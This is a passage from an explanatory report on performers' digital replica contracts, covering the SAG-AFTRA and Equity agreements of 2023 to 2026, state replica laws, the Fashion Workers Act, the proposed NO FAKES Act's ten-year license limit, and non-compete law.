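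The 2023 terms also affect perpetual clauses that performers signed earlier. Some extras and principal actors had accepted fine print letting a producer use their "simulated likeness and voice." In its FAQ, SAG-AFTRA argues that this language is void because studios must bargain with the union over replica use, but it acknowledges that no arbitrator has ruled on this. The union also says the new rules apply to any future use. If that is right, a studio with a broad perpetual clause from 2021 still needs the actor's consent before using her replica in a new union film.

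### What changed in 2026

The union and the studios reached their next agreement on May 2, 2026, and it runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030. Its main changes to the replica rules appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), written for the agents who negotiate actors' contracts.

| Issue | 2023 terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
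| Replica made from a film's own footage, with no scan | Unclear, because the definition required the performer's physical participation | An employment-based digital replica, with the same consent and pay rules |
| Changes that stay within the script | No consent needed; "scripted" left undefined | No consent needed, but only a script the performer had received by the last day she performed the scene counts |
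| Pay for an independently created digital replica | Freely negotiated, plus contributions to benefit funds | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals where a live actor would get them |
| Dubbing into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Use during a strike | Allowed if the performer had already consented | Banned if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work |
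| Sale of a replica to another company | The new owner needs consent for new uses | The original producer also stays responsible, unless the union approves the buyer |
| Reason for a scan | None required | The producer must have an "articulable business reason" |

The no-scan rule closes what could have become the largest loophole in the 2023 agreement. Without it, a producer that built a replica from ordinary footage might have argued that the actor took no part in making it, so the rules for employment-based replicas didn't apply. This problem arose within three years of the agreement, which the union won after a 118-day strike.

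A minimum price for independently created replicas should help performers who build their own copies and rent them out. Without one, producers could use competition between performers to push the price close to zero, which is roughly what happened to ordinary faces in the Chinese marketplaces. But the minimum only covers union productions, and producers won't license a replica that is worth less to them than a day's pay.

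The dubbing rule gives an actor a say over whether a digital replica of her voice is used in the Spanish version. Her consent doesn't protect the Spanish-speaking actor who would otherwise have recorded the part. Their interests conflict, because she can be paid for letting the replica replace him.

The strike rule matters because striking is the main way performers withhold their work together. If studios could finish films with replicas, they would have less to lose from a strike, and actors would win less by striking. After the 2023 agreement, SAG-AFTRA told members that producers could still use replicas during a strike to the extent that performers had already consented, and said this wouldn't weaken the strike. That was probably true while producers held few such consents, but it would have become less true each year. The 2026 agreement removes most of the problem, though studios can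 still make changes that never required consent.

The transfer rule makes the original producer responsible if a company that buys a replica misuses it. The producer is released only if the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the rules and submit to arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and can't withhold approval unreasonably.

A rule that gave performers a second company to pursue would have helped a performer with a claim against Lovo, the bankrupt voice company. It would help less if the original producer went bankrupt. SAG-AFTRA concedes in its FAQ that bankruptcy law may create exceptions to its consent rules.

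Neither agreement requires a studio to delete a replica or return the rights after a fixed time. Consent also survives the performer's death unless she limits it. The union restricted how studios can use replicas, but mostly not for how long. That makes sense because duration matters little when the permitted uses are narrow. But it leaves performers dependent on each later contract keeping the consent rule. A studio will still have the files in 2045, and a weaker union might have traded the rule away by then.

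### Synthetics, and why the union prefers replicas

Strong rights over replicas could encourage studios to use synthetic performers instead, because there is no performer to pay. The 2023 agreement required a producer to notify the union before using a synthetic performer in a human role and to bargain over what, if anything, the union would get in return, but it did not set a price.

Many people expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax," named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, in the 2026 contract. A producer who used a synthetic performer would pay a union fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. In *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios wouldn't consider the tax because they weren't yet using synthetic performers and don't like to set terms for a technology with no track record.

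As a compromise, producers instead agreed that they don't intend to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The synthetic is also compared with digital replicas, which may count as human performance for this purpose. A producer who wants to use a synthetic because a stunt is too dangerous for an actor would have to explain why a replica of the actor couldn't do it.

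Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetics can do nearly the same things. The difference is that a replica is based on a union member, who must consent and be paid. If he's right about their capabilities, few synthetics should pass the test.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value," though. Crabtree-Ireland's examples of legitimate uses are feats no human could perform and characters who are themselves artificial. A producer might argue that a cheaper cast let it make a better film, and nobody knows how an arbitrator would respond. Crabtree-Ireland thinks this uncertainty will deter studios. He expects negotiation and arbitration to take about a month, which is a long time for a production that has already booked its crew. The union can also seek damages above what a human would have earned.

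The test should help support the price of an unknown actor's replica, because it makes competing synthetic performers slower and riskier to use. It does less for the number of people who get work. A studio can satisfy the preference for human performance by filling a small part with a replica of someone it has used before, which takes a job from the actor who would have auditioned.

### Pay thresholds for exclusivity

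SAG-AFTRA's contract also has older rules that look much more like non-compete law. Studios often want exclusivity from a series regular, meaning she won't take certain work elsewhere while she is on the show. The contract limits the exclusivity a studio can demand from actors who earn less than a set amount, known as a money break.

The 2026 agreement raises these thresholds for contracts signed from July 1, 2027. The general ones double, from twice the union's minimum weekly rate to four times. Separate thresholds cover work in commercials. An actor on a half-hour show can currently agree to give up all commercial work if the studio guarantees her more than $15,000, presumably per episode. Under the new terms, she can't give up any of it below $20,000, and between $20,000 and $25,000 she can give up only commercials in which she appears on camera. An actor guaranteed $18,000 would therefore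 remain free to work for any advertiser, including those who want only her voice. On one-hour shows, the guarantee below which actors keep all their commercial work rises from $17,500 to $30,000.

Limits on option periods also depend on an actor's pay. An option lets a studio bring an actor back for another season, and while the studio decides, she may be unable to commit to anything else. This was one of the complaints behind the 2023 strike. The agreement that followed limited the period to 18 months from the start of a season's filming, for actors on new series contracts who earn less than $65,000 an episode on half-hour shows or $70,000 on longer ones. A studio can extend the period up to three times, by three months each, if it pays the actor an extra episode's fee each time. The 2026 agreement raises both thresholds by $5,000.

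These rules combine a pay threshold with a time limit and a charge for holding someone longer. The threshold fits the evidence on non-competes reasonably well, since low-paid signers were the ones who fell behind. This evidence is only an analogy for actors, as nobody seems to have studied what they earned before and after the thresholds changed.

The thresholds apply to exclusivity over the actor herself. The agents' summary lists nothing similar for exclusive rights to her replica, so an actor on the minimum rate could apparently promise one studio never to license a replica to any other. The studio would still need her consent for each project, but that requirement wouldn't give a rival access to the replica. In the earlier bidding examples, this type of clause was the most like a non-compete.

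### Agreements for other work

SAG-AFTRA has also won consent rules in several of the separate contracts it negotiates for work outside film. Its 2024 agreement with record companies requires consent and minimum pay before a label releases a recording that uses a replica of a singer's voice. Its 2025 video game agreement, which ended a strike that began in July 2024, lets performers suspend their consent to replica use during a strike. Film actors won a similar protection a year later.

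The union's commercials contract is a more useful model for limiting duration. It sets a maximum period of use for an advertisement. The agreement that took effect in April 2025 lengthened that period from 21 months to 24 and raised most pay rates by 5%, 4% and 3% over three years (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The limit covers the advertisement itself and isn't a rule about replicas, but it shows that large advertisers have long worked with contracts that expire, and that the two sides can trade length of use against pay.

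Scott Jacqmein's license to TikTok apparently had a one-year limit too, but he wasn't paid for each use and had no union minimum for his fee.

Security rules have also spread from one agreement to another. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that its film contract had no rules on storing replicas, unlike its agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company. The 2026 film contract requires producers to limit access to people with a legitimate business need and to make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent copying. Performers have a financial interest in these rules as well as a privacy interest, since they can't charge someone who uses a stolen copy.

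### Britain's scanning ballot and the Pact offer

In December 2025 the British performers' union Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win AI protections. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reports that 99.6% of those who voted said they would, on a turnout of 75.1%. The ballot was indicative and didn't commit anyone to refuse a scan, but it showed producers that they might soon have difficulty scanning performers.

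At the time, Equity was negotiating with Pact, the trade body for most British film and television producers. In June 2026, Equity's members also approved a deal with a separate Welsh trade body for programs made for S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. That deal requires informed consent before a producer digitally recreates or reuses a performance, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*.

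Pact's offer followed in November. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) reports that producers would get permission to use a replica in a specific project rather than "blanket consent." Performers would get paid when producers used their replicas. The offer also bars replica use during a strike wherever the use requires consent, in nearly the same words as SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement. Both limit access to people with a legitimate business need. One union's wording seems to have been the starting point for the other's.

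The proposed contract would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029 and raise minimum fees by 24.1% on films with budgets above £50 million and by 9% for television. The initial period of television use that a performer's fee covers would fall from 15 years to 10, so further payments would begin sooner. This change applies to recordings rather than replicas, but it's a direct example of a union negotiating a shorter period of use for a single payment.

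*Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) quotes Paul Fleming, Equity's general secretary, calling these "the best AI provisions in the business." The reported terms look about as strong as SAG-AFTRA's on consent and strikes, but weaker on training data, where Equity asked for informed consent and got no explicit protection. But British performers started from a worse position. British law gives people no general right to control their image, so a contract may be the only protection many of them have.

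Almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer, and Equity recommended accepting it. Voting closed on November 30, 2026, but no result appears to have been reported by December 5.

The scanning ballot doesn't fully explain the offer, since the two sides were also bargaining over pay and conditions at the time. But it addressed a problem that individual consent can't solve. An extra who refuses a scan on their own loses the day's work and the studio scans someone else, but the studio has to bargain if three quarters of the workforce might refuse.

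### Can a performer really say no?

In the United States, producers can still refuse to hire performers who decline to be scanned. When members asked whether this was allowed, SAG-AFTRA replied in 2024 that "the short answer is yes." The union said that producers had done this less openly before the contract, and that performers would now learn of the demand in advance and could decide whether they wanted the job.

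Advance notice helps somewhat, but Starr and colleagues found that few workers who learned of a non-compete early tried to negotiate. Forty-eight hours also gives an extra little time to find another job for the same day.

The stronger protection limits what the studio can get from a performer when it hires her. By refusing to hire anyone who won't agree, it can get a scan, consent to described uses in one film, and consent for other named films that will also employ her. It can't get the right to use her replica in whatever it may make in 2035. It would have to ask her again then, when she may no longer need the work. Limiting consent in this way is similar to replacing baseball's reserve clause with single-season contracts.

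The 2026 requirement that producers have a business reason to ask for a scan adds a little protection. They don't have to tell the performer the reason unless, presumably, someone challenges it. Most producers could come up with one, such as the possible need to fix a stunt, so the rule probably prevents only routinely scanning everyone in case the copies prove useful.

### Finding out about misuse

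A performer can't object to a use she doesn't know about. A leading actor would hear quickly if her replica appeared in a new film, but an extra would have to notice her own face in a digital crowd of thousands, possibly with her hair changed. She would also have trouble checking whether she was paid correctly under the rule for replicas within a film, because the producer decides how many days the work would have taken in person.

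SAG-AFTRA said after the 2023 deal that it was talking to companies offering tracking tools, but that many of them had lacked a viable business model until recently. It promised to have enough staff to enforce the rules. The contract gives the union two confidential meetings a year with each producer about its use of generative AI. The union may learn more from these meetings than from members' complaints, though it depends on what producers choose to tell it.

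The 2023 agreement limits claims over digital alteration to money, so a performer can't use arbitration to get a film withdrawn. A studio deciding whether to cheat would consider the likely award and the chance of getting caught. A background actor might be awarded a few days' pay, so detection would have to be very reliable to deter anyone. A large studio also has to protect its relationship with the union, which for now may matter more than the damages.

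### Training data

A studio doesn't need a replica of anyone if it can train a system on thousands of old performances and generate synthetic performers. Many SAG-AFTRA members wanted the union to forbid this in 2023. The union answered that it couldn't get a ban in that round of bargaining, that the writers' and directors' unions hadn't either, and that courts were still deciding whether training requires consent. It instead obtained a promise of regular meetings to discuss possible payment.

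The 2026 agreement adds a requirement that producers notify the union when an unaffiliated company pays them for the right to train a publicly available generative AI system on performances. If the union asks, the producer must also discuss the deal, including any money for performers, but does not have to pay performers anything. The requirement does not cover studios that train their own systems for internal use or license footage to a sister company.

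This gap affects pay differently from the others. Per-project consent protects a performer because buyers need something only she can give. But once a system has learned from everyone, one performer's refusal gives her little bargaining power, as in the earlier example of the two support agents. The synthetics test gives members some protection by limiting how studios can use the system's output. If arbitrators interpret that test loosely, the training terms won't make up for the lost protection.

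### Four years without another vote

SAG-AFTRA members ratified the 2026 agreement on June 4 with 91.42% in favor, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Turnout was 19.3%, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted yes. Some opponents told the Miami Herald that the agreement didn't go far enough on AI, and one complained that it normalizes replicas.

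That objection has some basis, because the contract treats a replica as a legitimate substitute for live work if the performer agrees and gets paid, and even counts it as human performance. SAG-AFTRA defended the 2023 deal by saying that federal labor law limits what it can insist on bargaining over, and that even a successful ban on replicas might have had unintended consequences, because the union can't control companies outside its contracts. If those companies could make films with replicas while union studios couldn't, some of the work would probably move to them.

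RedShark News objects that members gave up the right to strike over AI until 2030. Film contracts usually last three years, but the studios asked for a fourth for stability, and the union says it agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile. Since the 2023 rules needed repairs after less than three years, a four-year term is a considerable risk. The right to bargain over individual synthetics gives the union some way to respond in the meantime, but it has no comparable way to reopen the rules on training.

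### Work outside the contracts

Almost none of the people in the replica deals with known prices had a union contract for the work. Union agreements did not cover the TikTok avatars, the Fiverr recordings or the Chinese face rentals, and they would not cover an office worker's training videos. The agreements may help such people indirectly by giving a lawyer or agent a standard to cite. They may also hurt these workers if producers that want cheap, unrestricted replicas seek out non-union performers.

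Even studios that signed the 2026 agreement face weaker rules for micro-dramas, which are short serials shot vertically for phones. Many Chinese producers rent faces for AI versions of these serials. A studio that makes a micro-drama now can negotiate pay freely and doesn't have to follow all of the usual terms. If studios begin making them on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask for a meeting to discuss standards. If that fails, it can publish recommendations for performers to consider when they negotiate alone.

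## Which laws limit replica contracts?

Workers without a union contract have to rely on the law, and American law regulates how a buyer gets permission to use a replica more than how long that permission lasts. In California, New York and Illinois, some vague clauses are unenforceable if the worker signed them without a lawyer or a union. But a perpetual clause that describes how the replica will be used can still bind the worker. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that hasn't become law, would limit most licenses to ten years.

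There is no direct evidence of what these laws do to pay, so claims about it rest on their wording and on economic models.

### The test in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024) covers contracts for "personal or professional services," so it applies to a receptionist or a lecturer as well as to an actor. A replica clause in such a contract is unenforceable if all of these conditions hold:

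- The clause allows a digital replica to replace work the person would otherwise have done in person.
- The clause lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica license nor a union whose contract expressly covers replicas.

A lawyer counts only if the contract also states the commercial terms clearly and the worker signs or initials them. A talent agent who isn't a lawyer doesn't count.

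Suppose an extra with no lawyer or union signs this invented clause on the morning of a shoot:

> The Producer may use the Performer's voice and likeness, including digital replicas, in any production and for any purpose, forever.

The producer could use her replica in crowd scenes it would otherwise have hired her for. The phrase "any purpose" doesn't describe how the replica would be used, and nobody negotiated for her. The clause therefore meets every condition for being unenforceable.

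Now suppose the lead actor in a science fiction film has a lawyer, who negotiates this:

> For a single payment of $20,000, the Studio may forever use the Performer's digital replica to play Captain Mara Quill in sequels, television episodes and video games, including dialogue and scenes the Performer never recorded.

This clause lets the studio replace far more work than the extra's clause does, since the studio could make a tenth sequel without the performer. But the clause describes the replica's uses and she had a lawyer, and either fact would be enough to keep it enforceable.

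| Description of uses | Qualifying lawyer or union | Result for a perpetual clause that replaces live work |
|---|---|---|
| Any purpose | No | Unenforceable |
| Any purpose | Yes | Survives |
| One character, in listed kinds of production | No | Survives |
| One character, in listed kinds of production | Yes | Survives |

The test doesn't depend on duration or price, so these results would be the same if "forever" were changed to "three years" or if the studio had paid $20 for Captain Quill.

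The statute doesn't define "reasonably specific," and a court might decide that nobody can describe today how a studio will use a replica in 2060. The description requirement would then limit duration indirectly. But a careful buyer could probably meet the requirement by listing many particular uses, and an unrepresented worker is unlikely to object.

Most buyers of cheap replicas will presumably rely on a description, because lawyers are expensive. Scott Jacqmein got $750 for his TikTok avatar, only enough to pay for two hours with a lawyer who charged $375 an hour.

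A vague clause can also be enforceable if the uses fit the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. This exception seems reasonable for routine repairs, such as recreating a line that the wind drowned out. It resembles the exception in SAG-AFTRA's contract for changes that stay within the script.

The condition about replaced work may be the most useful one for buyers. Jacqmein's avatar promoted a puzzle app in Spanish, which he doesn't speak, so he couldn't have made that ad in person. Lawrence Ng couldn't have played a 20-year-old. A buyer could argue that the statute doesn't cover uses like these, however vaguely the contract describes them. The buyer would be right that the performer lost no live work, but she might still have charged for the replica if she hadn't already given it away in the contract.

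### When a clause fails

A clause that fails the California test is unenforceable only for new performances by the replica that are recorded on or after January 1, 2025. The rest of the contract remains in force. The cutoff date applies to the performance, not the contract, so a clause signed in 2015 can also fail. This helps people who signed broad releases before anyone could make a convincing replica of them.

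If studio A's clause failed the test in the earlier bidding example with two studios, the performer's pay would return from $400 to $1,000.

The California statute expressly does not affect exclusivity grants, including those related to a clause that fails. A performer who promised one company exclusive rights to her replica might therefore be unable to license it to another, even though the first company can't use it. This is an odd result for a law meant to protect her, though she would at least get back the live work that the replica would have replaced.

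The statute sets no penalty for using an unenforceable clause. A performer whose replica appears anyway would have to sue under another law, such as one that bars commercial use of a person's likeness without permission. She would first have to know that the clause was unenforceable, a problem workers also face with unenforceable non-competes.

New York has nearly the same law. The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* also voids a clause only if it meets all of the conditions. The law took effect in January 2025, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. Illinois's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, enacted in 2024, uses essentially the same test.

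New York's definition of a digital replica is narrower than California's, though. A California replica must be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. A New York replica must resemble the person so closely that a layperson couldn't readily distinguish it from the real voice or likeness, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Obligations Law*. A train announcement that an actor's friends recognize at once, but that sounds slightly robotic, might qualify in California but not in New York, which would benefit companies selling mediocre copies.

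All three laws apply to contracts for services, which leaves out some ways of acquiring a replica. Someone who uploads photographs to a face-rental marketplace isn't obviously performing a service. The anonymous employee whose company reportedly tied severance pay to rights in their likeness isn't obviously performing one either, because a severance agreement pays a person to leave. A court might read "services" broadly enough to include that agreement, but the employee, having just lost a job, would need to hire a lawyer to find out.

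### New York's rules for models

New York's Fashion Workers Act, in effect since June 2025, is more demanding. A modeling agency or its client needs a model's written consent to create or use her digital replica. The consent must be separate from her ordinary contract and must state the scope and purpose of the use, the rate of pay and the duration.

Suppose a clothing company photographs a model for a day and wants to use her replica to show next season's coats. Permission to use the photographs isn't enough. The company would need her consent to specific terms, such as catalog images on its website for 12 months at $100 a coat. Even without a lawyer, she could compare the price and end date with other offers.

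The separate consent also matters because an agency often handles a model's contracts and money. If the agency could license her replica under its general authority, it would have a reason to accept low fees, because it could collect commissions on many replicas without finding the models any work.

But the Act doesn't set a minimum rate or a maximum duration. A consent that offered $1 for perpetual use would apparently comply if those terms were clear. The model could refuse, and a company might be embarrassed to put that offer in writing. But if every agency asked for the same terms, she couldn't avoid them by switching agencies.

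The required terms could also help researchers because they include the price and length of each replica license, the two facts economists would need to find out how much buyers pay for additional years. Agencies and clients don't have to publish the consents, but a state agency or a union could collect them.

A company can avoid the rules by using a synthetic model. The Act protects real people's likenesses, so an advertisement like the one Guess ran in *Vogue* requires no model's consent.

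### What the NO FAKES Act would change

Congress has been considering replica legislation since 2023. The 2026 bill is the fourth version, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The 2025 version limited licenses to ten years for adults and five for minors, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *NO FAKES Act of 2025*.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) keeps both limits. It would give everyone, famous or not, a property right to authorize digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A living person could license this right but couldn't transfer ownership of it.

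Under the bill, an adult's license would need her own signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The bill originally allowed an authorized representative to sign, but the Senate Judiciary Committee removed that option for living adults. These requirements are stricter than the state test because each applies independently, so hiring a lawyer wouldn't make a vague license valid or extend one past ten years.

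If the actor who plays Captain Quill signed her clause in 2028, the studio would need a new license to use her replica in a new performance after 2038. She could then set a price based on what the character had become worth. If the films had failed, she would still have her $20,000.

The bill makes a license valid "only to the extent that" it lasts no more than ten years, so a perpetual license would apparently be shortened to ten years rather than voided. That is sensible if both sides made an honest mistake, but it gives buyers no reason to stop asking for perpetual rights. Some performers would never learn that their licenses had expired.

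A court would have to approve a minor's license, which would end after five years or on the minor's 18th birthday, whichever came first. This addresses the case of a child who becomes famous after a parent has signed away her likeness.

### The union exemption and other gaps

The bill's licensing rules don't apply to licenses governed by a union contract that "addresses digital replicas." An actor in a SAG-AFTRA film could therefore consent to a use with no end date, while a nonunion actor making a stock avatar couldn't. The exemption makes sense as long as unions insist on consent for each new project, which protects most performers better than a ten-year limit would. But a contract that let studios use replicas without restriction would also address replicas, so a weak union, or one an employer had helped set up, could bargain away a protection that nonunion workers would keep.

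The exemption also covers the rules for minors, including court approval. A 12-year-old could therefore lose that protection because of a contract that adult performers negotiated, which seems harder to justify.

After a license expires, the buyer could keep using works it had already made, if it followed the license's terms. Without that rule, a studio would have to withdraw a film from streaming after ten years, and few investors would finance one. But an avatar company could generate 10,000 stock clips in the last month of a license and, if the license allowed it, rent them out for decades. The time limit would do more for an actor whose clients need new dialogue than for an extra whose replica only has to stand in a crowd.

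The bill doesn't mention renewals. A studio might ask for an option to extend the license by another ten years for $1. A court could treat that as a single 20-year license and cut it to ten. But baseball's owners relied for decades on the argument that each one-year renewal included the right to another.

Here is how the laws treat each of the five main terms of a replica clause.

| Term | State contract laws | Fashion Workers Act | NO FAKES Act, if passed |
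|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No limit | Consent must state it | Ten years for adults, unless a union contract governs |
| Permitted uses | Description needed only if there is no qualifying lawyer or union | Consent must state scope and purpose | Reasonably specific description, unless a union contract governs |
| Exclusivity of the replica | No limit | No limit | Allowed |
| Transferability | No limit | No limit | No outright sale during life, but a license can allow sublicensing |
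| Pay | No minimum | Consent must state the rate | No minimum |

None of these laws restricts exclusive rights to a replica. In the earlier bidding examples, exclusivity was the term that made a clause most like a non-compete. The NO FAKES Act would let a performer give one studio exclusive rights for ten years, while most non-competes last two years or less.

The ban on assignment wouldn't prevent this or stop a studio from passing the replica on. The bill treats a company as a "right holder" if a license lets it authorize uses, and right holders can grant licenses. A performer would remain the owner, but a rival studio might get her replica without speaking to her.

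The bill would protect people with old contracts less than California law does. If a license or contract covers the use of a replica, liability would arise only if the parties signed it after the bill became law. *America's Got Talent* contestants who signed perpetual releases in 2023 would gain no protection against the companies that hold those releases.

The bill has two other limits that would matter to ordinary workers. It covers only replicas made available to the public, so a company that used an employee's replica only in its internal training videos would probably be outside it. It also exempts "fleeting or negligible" uses, which may well include an extra's face in a digital crowd, so the replicas that set off the 2023 dispute could have the least protection.

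Performers with a valid claim would be in a much stronger position than they are now. A company that knowingly used an unauthorized replica would owe $25,000 for each work containing it, or the performer's losses plus the company's profits from the use, whichever was greater. A court could also order the company to stop, and would have to make it pay a winning performer's reasonable legal fees. Under SAG-AFTRA's contract, performers can win only money for a claim over digital alteration. The legal fees may matter most to someone who earned $750 from an avatar, because few lawyers would sue TikTok for a share of that sum.

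The bill could also prevent states from adopting stricter limits. It would override state-law claims over replicas in expressive works, such as films, except those under laws that existed on January 2, 2025. The California and New York contract laws were in force by then, so they would probably survive. A state that later limited film replicas to three years might have trouble giving performers a way to enforce the limit.

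### Why the bill has stalled

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its Republican sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but can be blocked by any senator. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, objected.

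According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz was worried about free speech and asked whether the bill might cover satire from *The Onion* or AI videos like those President Trump posts. The bill exempts satire and parody only when the use is "consistent with the public interest," and a judge would have to decide what that means. So his concern has some basis, even if most satirists would probably win.

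Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is." The reported argument was about free speech, not licensing. If free speech is the only obstacle, senators could narrow the rules on satire without changing the ten-year limit.

Cruz said he was happy to work with Blackburn, but the bill doesn't appear to have passed the Senate by December 5, 2026. The House would also have to pass it. If the bill isn't law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

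### Should anyone be able to sell a likeness forever?

The ten-year limit is a compromise between treating a likeness as property that can be freely sold and barring people from giving it up at all. In its 2024 report, the U.S. Copyright Office similarly recommended letting people license their replica rights but not assign them outright, and limiting how long a license could last.

American law began to treat a likeness as property in a dispute between two chewing gum companies. One had exclusive rights to use a baseball player's picture and wanted to stop the other from using it. A federal appeals court recognized a "right of publicity" in 1953, as Mundy-Jackson recounts. At that time, the reserve clause let only one team hire the player, but he could choose which company used his picture to sell gum.

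Lawyers have since defended the property view in several ways. They argue that a celebrity worked to become famous and deserves the proceeds. They also argue that without a property right, strangers could profit from her fame for free, so she would have less reason to develop it, and shoppers might wrongly believe she had endorsed a product. Mundy-Jackson argues that needing so many justifications may be a sign of weakness. That doesn't seem right, since people can also defend private ownership of houses in several ways.

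A better objection, at least for questions about pay, is that most of these arguments are about fame, which extras don't have. An extra's replica is valuable because it can do a day's work, so a permanent license to use it looks more like a permanent claim on her labor than like the sale of a famous name.

If a singer breaks a contract to perform, an American court may make her pay damages, but it won't order her to sing. The entrepreneur in Hart and Moore's model has bargaining power for the same reason, since no one can force the entrepreneur to work. A perpetual replica clause gives the buyer a performance that no court would order the performer to give in person.

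In *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012), the law professor Jennifer Rothman argued that the law should restrict transfers of publicity rights. If someone else owns the publicity rights in a person's identity, that owner can decide what the person appears to endorse. Creditors or a former spouse might even acquire the rights against the person's will. Rothman also argued that courts already restricted transfers more often than they admitted.

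The Judiciary Committee's version of the NO FAKES Act bars involuntary transfers of replica rights during a person's lifetime, including through bankruptcy or a court order. A performer who couldn't pay her debts would keep the right to her own replica. But a long exclusive license could still give someone else control of it, so a ban on assignment would accomplish little without a time limit on licenses.

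Mundy-Jackson goes further, arguing that courts should refuse to enforce perpetual licenses for AI-generated performances unless legislators expressly allow them. In his view, these licenses involve personhood as well as commercial rights. He compares them with property rights in biological material, which courts have often limited because the material came from a person's body. His objection also applies when the two sides have equal bargaining power. Under his approach, courts would probably refuse to enforce the Captain Quill clause even though a lawyer negotiated it.

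The argument may be hardest to make in states that already have replica statutes. California's legislature listed the conditions that make a replica clause unenforceable and didn't include a perpetual term. A studio could argue that the legislature considered perpetual terms and chose not to bar them. A performer in a state without a replica statute might have more success, though she would be asking the judge to accept a new theory.

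Mundy-Jackson acknowledges the main counterargument, that perpetual deals can benefit both parties. A retiring actor might want to license her replica because her own career is over. Forbidding the sale wouldn't protect her from losing live work, since she has none ahead for the replica to undercut, and a large payment now could be worth more to her than the chance to bargain again at 85.

A ten-year limit would cost such a seller more the longer her replica stays useful. In the earlier estimate for Connor Yeates, whose license paid about €1,530 a year, permanent rights were worth €30,700 at an interest rate of 5%. The first ten years account for only about €11,800 of that. A ten-year limit would therefore cut what a buyer might pay him at the start by more than 60%, although he could sell the rights to later years when they came.

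If the buyer expects the replica to go out of date quickly and discounts at 20% a year, the first ten years are worth about €6,400 of the €7,700 total. The limit would then cost Yeates very little, but it would also give him little protection, because the buyer would already have had most of the use it wanted.

The freedom to license a digital replica is worth less to an actor who can't get work without doing so. If every studio demands perpetual rights, a young actor's signature is poor evidence that the deal benefits her, and a limit that binds all the studios could leave her better off. A retiring actor can decline the deal. A single rule for both will be too strict for the older actor or too lenient for the younger one. The NO FAKES Act would restrict the older actor somewhat too much in order to protect the younger one better.

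The older actor's license could also affect people who had no part in it, since her replica would compete with living actors for roles. Such competition isn't usually a reason to ban a contract. She would also have competed with them if she had put off retirement for ten years, and nobody would have thought of stopping her. But unlike her, the replica could play several parts at once.

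## Can non-compete or antitrust law reach these clauses?

Non-compete law probably applies to a perpetual replica clause only if the clause also stops the worker from performing for other buyers. Antitrust law can stop buyers from agreeing not to pay for likenesses, but a clause that one studio adopts on its own is much harder to challenge. No court appears to have ruled on a digital replica license under either body of law, so most conclusions about these licenses are inferences from older cases.

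### Where American law stands on non-competes

State law mostly governs non-competes in the United States. In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to ban nearly all of them by rule, for freelancers as well as employees. The rule would have ended about 30 million existing contracts, according to the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

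A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, concluding that the FTC had no authority to make it. The FTC appealed, but in September 2025, under a new administration, its commissioners voted 3–1 to drop the appeal. Ferguson, who by then chaired the agency, had voted against the rule because he also thought the FTC lacked that authority.

The FTC now brings cases against individual employers instead, as Paul Weiss' *FTC Shifts Approach to Non-Compete Enforcement* explains. The day before it dropped the appeal, it announced a case against Gateway Services, a pet cremation company that had barred nearly all its employees from working in the industry for a year after leaving. The FTC could in principle challenge replica clauses the same way, though only one company at a time, because its power over unfair methods of competition isn't limited to non-competes.

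State legislatures have been more active, with lawmakers in more than 35 states introducing over 150 bills to restrict non-competes in a little over three years, according to Foley's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026*. Washington State will ban nearly all non-competes from June 30, 2027, and at least six states adopted new limits for health care workers in 2026, according to Becker's *The state-by-state noncompete crackdown* (2026). *Health Care Non-Compete Legislation Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Virginia employers can no longer enforce a non-compete against a worker they dismiss without cause unless they pay severance or something similar.

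Florida, by contrast, has allowed employers since July 2025 to keep some highly paid workers, including independent contractors, from joining a competitor for up to four years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Makes It Easier to Stop Employees Competing After Leaving* (2025). Kansas also passed a law favoring employers in 2025, but Faegre Drinker's *Top 10 Noncompete Developments of 2025* describes it as covering mainly agreements not to solicit, which are narrower than non-competes.

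### Terms that work like a non-compete

A contract can keep a worker from changing jobs without expressly forbidding it, so the FTC's rule covered any term that "functions to prevent" someone from taking another job or starting a business after leaving. A confidentiality agreement could fall under the rule, for example, if it covered so much ordinary knowledge that a worker couldn't work in her field without breaking it.

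That rule is void, but some state courts ask a similar question. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court struck down confidentiality terms that would have permanently kept a trading firm's former employee out of his profession.

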